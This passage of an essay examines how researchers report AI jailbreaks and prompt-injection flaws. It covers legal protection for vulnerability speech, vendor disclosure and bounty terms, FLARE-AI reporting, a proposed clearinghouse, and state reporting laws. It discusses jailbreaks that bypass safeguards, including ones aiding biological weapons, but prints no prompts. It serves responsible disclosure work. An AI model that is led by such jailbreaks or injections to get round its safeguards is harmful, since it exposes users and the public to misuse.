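American researchers can't rely on the Covenant, so they usually turn to the First Amendment, which stops the government from restricting speech. *Hacking Speech* (Matwyshyn, 2013) examines how far the amendment protects "vulnerability speech", speech that identifies a serious flaw but might also help criminals.

Her main example is Barnaby Jack, who made a cash machine spew fake money on stage at a hacker conference in 2010. The model was for sale on eBay, so he could study its code at home for months beforehand. He explained each step to the audience, and the manufacturers later fixed the flaws. Security researchers generally assume that the First Amendment fully protects a talk like this, but many judges and law professors would instinctively see it as encouraging crime. Matwyshyn concludes that the law is unclear because the Supreme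 Court has never decided how far the Constitution protects instructions that others can use to commit crimes.

Lower courts have reached different results. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), an appeals court allowed the families of three murder victims to sue the publisher of books that a contract killer had followed. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), another court protected a magazine that had described a dangerous sexual practice, although a reader died after trying it. Paladin had conceded that it knew and intended that criminals would use its books, while Hustler had warned readers not to attempt the practice. This suggests that a researcher's purpose and warnings matter, but two cases with such different facts provide little guidance.

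Legal scholars have proposed ways to decide when to protect speech that makes crime easier. Matwyshyn describes Eugene Volokh's proposal to protect it except when the speaker tells a few people who are known to be likely to use it for crime, when it has almost no lawful value, or when it could cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear attack or a plague. Matwyshyn would instead consider the speaker's stated goal, the venue's reputation, how scarce the information is, and what the speaker did to reduce the risk.

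Most published jailbreaks would be safe under Volokh's test, but one that gave real help in starting an epidemic wouldn't be. Matwyshyn's last factor would favour a researcher who told the vendor first and withheld dangerous details. Her scarcity factor is harder to apply, because information that nobody else has published is more useful to both defenders and attackers.

#### Code that does something

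Exploit code raises a further problem because it can both express an idea and carry out an attack. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. The court reasoned that the government could regulate what the program did, even if this also restricted speech.

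On this reasoning, how well the First Amendment protects a jailbreak prompt may depend on whether a court treats it as ordinary speech or as working code.

The First Amendment also covers less of the research than van Daalen's right to science would. It mainly protects people who talk about a vulnerability, and doesn't permit them to break into a system to find one. It restrains the government but not a company that closes a researcher's account. It doesn't support a duty to disclose either, since a law that forced researchers to speak could violate it.

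### A researcher who breaks the terms of service

Suppose a researcher lives in an EU country that has no legal defence for security research. She pays for an account with an American chatbot whose terms forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards. She sends it 3,000 prompts to measure how readily it helps with credit card fraud, and finds a universal jailbreak. She never sees another user's data. She tells the vendor, waits 60 days, then publishes her success rates and the type of safeguard that failed, but not the prompt. The vendor closes her account, threatens to sue her and complains to the police.

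No court has settled a case like this under the right to science, so any answer extends the texts and van Daalen's argument to new facts. The researcher's position is strongest if she is prosecuted, because the state itself would then be interfering with her research. EU countries' hacking offences implement an EU directive, so Article 13 of the Charter should apply. Article 10 of the European Convention also protects her publication. Because her test was systematic, affected nobody's privacy and led to a report that could help the vendor, the prosecutor would find it hard to explain why punishing her was necessary.

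The lawsuit is less clear. If the vendor sues because she published, she can argue that any contractual limit on publishing should be reasonable and proportionate, although the General Comment doesn't bind the court. If the vendor sues because she tested the model, the right helps her less, since nothing in these texts entitles her to use a private service on her own terms. The vendor might still struggle to show that her 3,000 prompts cost it anything.

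The researcher can do very little about her closed account, because the vendor can probably keep her out until a parliament passes a law that gives her an appeal or guaranteed access. The Committee's view that states should protect researchers from private interference is a good argument for such a law.

Small changes to the facts would weaken her case considerably. If she had used the jailbreak to read other people's chats, their privacy would justify a penalty. If the prompt had produced real help with a nerve agent and she had published it in full, the state's duty to prevent foreseeable harm would count against her. And if she had told nobody about the jailbreak, she would have breached the duty that van Daalen attaches to the right.

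## Who should report a weakness, to whom, and on what terms

Most countries' laws don't require researchers to report what they find, so reporting depends largely on habit and trust. Beardsley and Larson appeal to organisations with a slogan borrowed from the US Department of Homeland Security, "See Something, Say Something", which the Department uses to encourage people to tell the authorities about suspicious activity. On this analogy, security researchers are observant citizens who notice a weakness before a criminal or a foreign government uses it.

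Beardsley and Larson ask researchers only to notify whoever can fix the problem, and they think most researchers already do. They ask more of organisations, which sometimes meet unexpected reports with fear and suspicion. An organisation should admit a problem before it has all the details, keep the researcher informed and avoid legal threats. Asking a lawyer for advice is normal, but punishing the person who reported the flaw is likely to alienate other researchers too.

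Much of this advice is mandatory for US federal agencies but voluntary for AI companies. A CISA directive requires agencies to publish a security contact for every .gov domain and a disclosure policy for all their internet-facing systems. They must also promise not to pursue legal action against people who follow the policy in good faith.

### Whether a finder has a duty to report

Most people accept that you should save somebody from serious harm if you can do it without sacrificing much. The usual example in philosophy is a child drowning in a shallow pond. A researcher who knows that a chatbot leaks private conversations may be in a similar position, since one email could protect many people and perhaps nobody else knows to send it.

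The strength of this duty depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely a report is to prevent it, and how much of a burden reporting puts on the finder. The duty is strong for a leak like the one in Grok and much weaker for one more jailbreak of a model that already has hundreds.

Researchers who tested a live system without permission have an additional reason to report. They exposed other people to some risk, and the main possible justification was getting the weakness fixed. If they say nothing, those people bore the risk for no reason. Someone who finds a flaw while using a product normally, as requilence thought they had, has only the same duty to report as any bystander.

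A finder owes people a warning with enough detail for the vendor to locate the problem, but not weeks of unpaid work on a polished demonstration. The finder may therefore ask for payment for further help, but demanding money in return for silence is extortion.

#### Fear of reprisal

The burden of reporting a weakness depends heavily on how the vendor behaves. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) cites a US government survey in which 60% of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Even so, 92% generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. Most didn't expect money, but 70% expected regular updates. Those who published without coordinating had often given up on a vendor that communicated badly.

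These figures are old. Elazari (2018) quoted the 92% in a conference talk years before *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's promise not to prosecute good-faith research. The fear may have eased since then, although Park and Thomas's recent interviews suggest it hasn't gone away.

A dispute in May 2026 gave researchers a new reason to worry. A researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows vulnerabilities, along with exploit code, after trying to report them to Microsoft. According to Simpson, the researcher alleges that Microsoft deleted the account they used to report bugs. Microsoft said the researcher had bypassed proper coordination and enabled crime, and it mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit. After other researchers objected, the company said it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research.

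If the allegation is true, Microsoft made it much harder for Nightmare Eclipse to do the right thing and deserves part of the blame for what followed. But losing one reporting channel mainly justifies trying another. The researcher could have gone to CERT/CC or published a warning without the exploit code. Releasing the code put Windows users at risk, though they had no part in the dispute. Reasonable fear of a vendor can excuse a researcher from contacting it directly, and can even excuse silence if no safe route exists, but it doesn't excuse giving attackers a working exploit.

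### Where the comparison with public safety fails

A security researcher usually reports a weakness to the company that made the mistake. The report may embarrass the company, which can deny the problem, play it down or threaten the researcher.

Simpson writes that in 2020 Voatz, whose voting app was used in several US elections, denied flaws found by MIT researchers, withdrew its legal protection for independent researchers and, by some accounts, reported one of them to the FBI. The bug bounty platform HackerOne then removed Voatz.

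Simpson compares disclosure with whistleblowing instead, because both depend on people trusting the reporting channel. This comparison is closer, but whistleblowing laws typically protect people who report their own employer's wrongdoing, so they usually wouldn't help an outsider who reports an honest coding mistake.

A researcher who reports a flaw in an AI system may have broken the vendor's terms to find it, unlike a passer-by who notices a suspicious bag and tells the police. The report itself can also help attackers, because a good report of a universal jailbreak contains the jailbreak, whereas a description of the bag doesn't help anyone build a bomb.

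There is also no equivalent of the police number for reporting AI flaws. Longpre's *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* says that people who find them now tend to tell nobody, email a single company, or post the flaw on social media before somebody else does. A campaign urging people to "say something" won't change this much unless they know whom to tell.

### How 264 AI vendors handle reports

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked at what happens when a researcher tries to tell the vendor. They took 264 companies from the market analyst Gartner's lists of AI products and searched the companies' websites, the main bounty platforms and the standard files where websites list a security contact. They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Two of them independently labelled a sample of 100 passages and agreed well (Cohen's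 kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They also used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

They sorted the vendors into three groups:

- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) explain which AI problems people can report.
- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) accept reports but have no rules specifically for AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel.

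"Restrictive" sounds more hostile than most of these companies are. Of the 264 vendors, 96 had no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability, so at most seven of the restrictive vendors have a channel but turn AI reports away. Vendors of data-science platforms were the most likely to have no channel (68%), and their products may be harder for outsiders to access. A silent vendor may also be willing to fix a prompt injection that leaks customers' data, because it counts as an ordinary security failure.

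A "proactive" vendor is clear but doesn't necessarily welcome every report. Google and Meta are among the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues call active supporters, yet both exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. The table shows how often policies that mentioned a problem accepted or excluded it.

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
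| Getting past authorisation checks | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues report that jailbreaks are in scope in 27% of policies, which is only three out of eleven. Even in this small sample, it is clear enough that vendors readily accept reports of attacks that take something from them or their customers, but are much less keen to receive reports about what a model will output.

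Vendors most often said they excluded a problem because it had no demonstrable security impact or was expected behaviour. Others said it was hard to reproduce, low in risk or impossible to patch. One reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks was that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". That is a reasonable ground for excluding jailbreaks that at worst produce rude text, but not those that help someone build a weapon, because the victims would be outside the session.

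Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. Most involved content that AI systems produced, which is where the policies are weakest. The incident database probably exaggerates this mismatch because it relies on journalists and users, and a chatbot's offensive answer makes an easier news story than a stolen model.

Policies that mentioned AI were better in other ways too. About two thirds offered researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% gave a timetable for responding, compared with 31%. Companies with experienced security teams are probably more likely both to mention AI and to include these terms, so the figures don't show that mentioning AI improves a policy.

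### Why jailbreaks are hard to report

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in AI Frontiers about jailbreak reports, the kind that vendors are most reluctant to take. They complain that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak, that those with bounty programmes impose very broad NDAs, and that developers grade the reports themselves, often by undisclosed rules. Barton-Cooper is the researcher whose report to xAI got only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several leading developers and has personal contacts at others. Even so, he finds that developers dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and never guarantee that they will act.

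Their account is a little too bleak in saying that somebody who isn't accepted onto a bounty programme, or won't sign an NDA, has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak that helps with biological or similar weapons. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* included a form through which anyone could submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. The company's bug bounty policy of May 2026 also gave an email address for jailbreaks, although it excluded them from rewards. Anthropic promised to acknowledge ordinary vulnerability reports within three working days, but it's unclear whether this covered jailbreaks sent by email.

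Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some vendors stay silent because they fear being sued. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its risks might later help people prove negligence. They add that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position.

This shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of that worry. Ignoring a report would also be legally risky, because the researcher still has a copy of the email and a jury might think worse of a company that read a warning and did nothing than of one that tried to fix the problem. Understaffing explains an automated reply at least as well as fear of liability does.

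### What the bounty terms forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic pay well for jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons. OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July, when it made its biology bounty a permanent private programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000, as of May 2026. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks, which it opened after the Fable 5 shutdown, has very different terms.

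| Programme | Who can take part | Top reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | No findings, if the April terms still apply |
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they are in it; anything else needs consent |
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone, without an NDA | None | The findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

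OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), an earlier round with short terms, put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement explicitly covers jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, and it also covers the test questions, the details of the safeguards and the names of other participants.

Participants get a chance of money, and Anthropic also gives them a free version of the model to attack, so they can test it without worrying that the company will close their account. But Anthropic decides whether a jailbreak has revealed enough harmful information, using an internal rubric and its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI's rule is easier to check, since one prompt has to get answers to all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation, but somebody at OpenAI still has to decide whether the answers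 are good enough. A researcher whose submission fails may end up with no money and no right to tell anyone about it.

Outside the biology programme, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that excludes jailbreaks. It rewards prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, but only if they work at least half the time. That threshold excludes flukes, but it also excludes an attack that steals someone's email one time in ten, which would still be worth fixing.

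Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing supports them. In May, Quartz (2026) reported a similar change, when Anthropic let its Glasswing partners share the vulnerabilities they found with regulators, industry bodies and the public. But severity probably matters too. A software vulnerability becomes much less useful to attackers after people install the patch, while instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous after the vendor has blocked the jailbreak that produced them.

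Even Anthropic's more open terms give it considerable control. Under its bug bounty policy for ordinary vulnerabilities, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and lets them report similar flaws to other companies. But it asks them not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for giving it. Taken literally, this bars a researcher from going to CERT/CC if Anthropic never answers. When Anthropic finds vulnerabilities in other people's software, it follows a fixed schedule and doesn't need the vendor's permission to publish.

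### Whether to ban non-disclosure agreements

Albert argues in *Everything Old Is New Again* that some bug bounty terms undo the bargain behind coordinated disclosure. Companies sometimes direct everyone who finds a vulnerability to a bounty platform, then accept the report only under a confidentiality agreement that may have no end date. The researcher must then stay silent whether or not the company fixes anything. Albert, a lawyer, advises researchers that courts won't always enforce such terms, and calls on companies and platforms to ban agreements that require non-disclosure.

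Schneier agrees, but one could object that nobody has to sign a bounty agreement, since a researcher who wants to publish can turn down the money and email the vendor instead. That objection is fair if the vendor reads its email. But if the bounty platform is the only route that works, a researcher who refuses to sign can't report the flaw at all. Users then lose the most, even though nobody consulted them.

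A complete ban on permanent secrecy would go too far for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons. It's reasonable to keep the working prompt, the model's answers and the test questions secret permanently. The prompt may still work against another company's model after the first company has fixed its own, much as an old public jailbreak worked unchanged on a newer DeepSeek model. The answers could help somebody years later, and even the test questions might show an amateur which steps experts consider important.

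None of these reasons applies to disclosing that a jailbreak existed, when the researcher reported it, or how long the vendor took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that covers harmful outputs and full prompts but lets researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also let them tell governments and other affected vendors about the jailbreak. This would achieve most of what Albert wants without publishing anything dangerous. Albert's ban is the better rule for ordinary software bugs, which don't produce instructions for a weapon.

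### A standard report and a coordination centre

Even with better contracts, a researcher whose jailbreak works on five models would still have to write five reports. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025), Longpre and Appel summarised a plan from 34 specialists in machine learning, security, law and policy to replace these with one standard report. It would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies the flaw violates. Tags would help the recipient decide what to handle first.

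If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also include how often the flaw appears, for example in 37 out of 200 attempts.

Longpre and Appel also want developers to pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws, and to let people report anonymously and still exchange messages about the fix. A central Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the standard reports and pass them to everyone who could help, including suppliers of training data and sites that host models. Otherwise, a vendor whose product uses someone else's model might never hear about a flaw in that model.

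### How a report travels through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, which researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other institutions released in July 2026, puts part of this plan into practice. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

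Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT and an open-weight model. The report would go through these steps:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the researcher gets directions to the proper authorities and can't continue, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
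2. The form then shows only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report has up to 30. The researcher can specify the version of each model and how they reached it, which developers say they need because people use the same model through websites, programming interfaces and other companies' products.
3. The software suggests which of the vendors' policies the flaw may violate and who should receive the report.
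4. It produces a report that both people and other programs can read. The researcher can download this and stop there, and the server doesn't have to keep a copy.
5. Alternatively, the researcher chooses from dozens of developers, government agencies, incident databases and coordinators, and FLARE-AI sends the report to all of them.

If the researcher also sends the report to CERT/CC, CERT/CC handles it through the system it uses for ordinary software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's specialists review the report and, if it warrants further action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. The specialists can also assign a CVE number and publish a note. CERT/CC may notice that the same weakness affects a product the researcher never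 tested.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers use early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws. They corrected confusing terms and other problems the researchers found. They haven't yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

FLARE-AI can't override a vendor's terms. A researcher who uses it to send a report to Anthropic and CERT/CC at the same time would go against Anthropic's request not to tell third parties first, if that request covers the flaw. Vendors that support FLARE-AI should say explicitly that people may use it to report to them and to third parties at the same time.

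### An independent clearinghouse

FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't grade them, pay for them or set deadlines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do all of this for jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, work with outside specialists to rate each jailbreak on a common scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish with credit and pay a bounty from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

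Developers already agree with part of the case for a clearinghouse. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process by which developers tell each other about serious risks and how to reduce them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement to share such information, but only with each other. A clearinghouse could also reach companies outside the Forum, and it would include outside researchers.

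Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to publish their grading rules, accept jailbreak reports year-round and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company's leaders overruled the expert, the company would have to count the case in its published statistics. This is a clever way to handle a vendor that insists on making the final decision.

#### Floods of poor reports

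Making it easier to report real flaws also makes it easier to send worthless reports. According to CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order*, MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, has admitted it can't keep up with the volume of reports. FLARE-AI could make this worse because it lets one careless person send the same bad report to dozens of recipients.

A clearinghouse could reduce the work of checking reports that go to several vendors. Suppose people send 1,000 reports to ten vendors each, and 5% of the reports are valid, the same share as cURL received in 2025. Without a clearinghouse, the vendors would have to check 10,000 copies to find 50 real flaws. If a clearinghouse checked each report once and forwarded only the valid ones to all ten vendors, it would do 1,000 checks and the vendors would do 500 in total.

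However, the clearinghouse would then need enough staff to do most of the work, and a mistake there would hide a real flaw from everyone. Requiring a success rate and a working example in each report would help, since staff could rerun the example before reading the rest. Anthropic already closes unverified AI-written reports submitted to its bounty programme. When it reports flaws to others, it generally has a human researcher confirm each finding and labels those that came from AI. Anyone who uses AI to find flaws on a large scale should do the same.

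Identity checks would deter time-wasters, but also people who fear reprisal. A clearinghouse could check identities without giving names to vendors. People who don't trust the clearinghouse with their names would still need a way to report anonymously, even if their reports had to wait longer.

#### Leaks

Every additional recipient is another place from which a report can leak. If each of $n$ recipients independently has a probability $q$ of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

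$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1%, an illustrative figure, the risk is about 3% with three recipients and 26% with thirty. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes a recent case in which Hyunwoo Kim reported a serious vulnerability called Dirty Frag to the Linux kernel's security team, intending it to stay secret while the developers prepared a fix. Several parties became involved and the embargo broke. Jericho thinks a kernel vulnerability affects too many vendors for full coordination to be possible.

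FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, but the recipients keep copies. Some recipients are public databases that publish what they receive, so a researcher shouldn't send them a working jailbreak. The researcher should send the full prompt only to a coordinator and the vendors who need it, and can send the databases a general description after the fix.

A clearinghouse would be a more attractive target, especially if it hosted collections of jailbreaks for developers to train their safeguards on, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest. It would then have to store the most dangerous prompts for much longer than an embargo lasts. That may be worth doing, but on a separate system from the one that receives public reports, so that a break-in to the reporting system doesn't expose the whole collection.

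#### Vendors that ignore reports

None of these systems can make a developer fix anything. FLARE-AI could deliver Barton-Cooper's report to xAI more neatly, but xAI could ignore it again. A coordinator can, however, publish the weakness, as CERT/CC did with Kuszmar's jailbreak. An independent researcher may be too afraid to do that, even without an NDA.

If companies do ignore reports to avoid creating evidence, a clearinghouse would also remove that incentive, because an independent body would already have checked and dated each report. The main danger is that the companies paying for the clearinghouse would influence it. It should therefore be able to announce, without the vendor's permission, that a vendor has left a serious jailbreak unfixed, though it should never publish the prompt for a weapon-related jailbreak. If developers won't fund an organisation with that power, governments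 may have to.

### When the law sends reports to the state

China and the European Union already require companies to report some vulnerabilities to the authorities. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if nobody has exploited it and no patch exists. Researchers generally must not publish a vulnerability before there is a fix, or share an unpublished one with any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

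In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the Log4Shell vulnerability to the American foundation that maintained the affected software, as CISA would want a researcher to do. Because the company hadn't promptly told the Chinese government as well, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with it for six months.

It isn't clear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under these rules. If it does, a researcher in China could tell DeepSeek and Anthropic about a jailbreak that works on their models, but couldn't send it to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI. The two-day deadline gets every report to the state quickly, so the state could warn other companies, but it could also use the report for spying before a patch is ready. Nobody outside the Chinese government can tell how often such spying happens.

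The EU's duty is narrower. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report a vulnerability once they know attackers are exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no more than 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

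By then at least one attacker has the vulnerability, so telling the government adds much less risk than it does under the Chinese rules. The duty falls on the manufacturer, so a researcher who finds a flaw in good faith doesn't have to report it to anyone. But the law also does nothing for a researcher whose report a vendor ignores, unless attackers start using the flaw. It covers products and the remote services they depend on, so it may miss chatbots that people use only through a website.

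The EU's AI Act requires separate reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but these too come only after something has gone wrong. Longpre and colleagues say that FLARE-AI isn't designed to produce these reports, so a company can't use it to meet its legal duty to report.

European governments may also want vulnerabilities for their own purposes. A draft German reform from August 2026 would require the country's cybersecurity office to pass unpatched vulnerabilities to the foreign intelligence service. If it became law, a researcher who wanted a flaw fixed would have good reason to report it directly to the vendor or to a coordinator in another country. As a result, the office would learn about fewer of the weaknesses it is supposed to protect people from.
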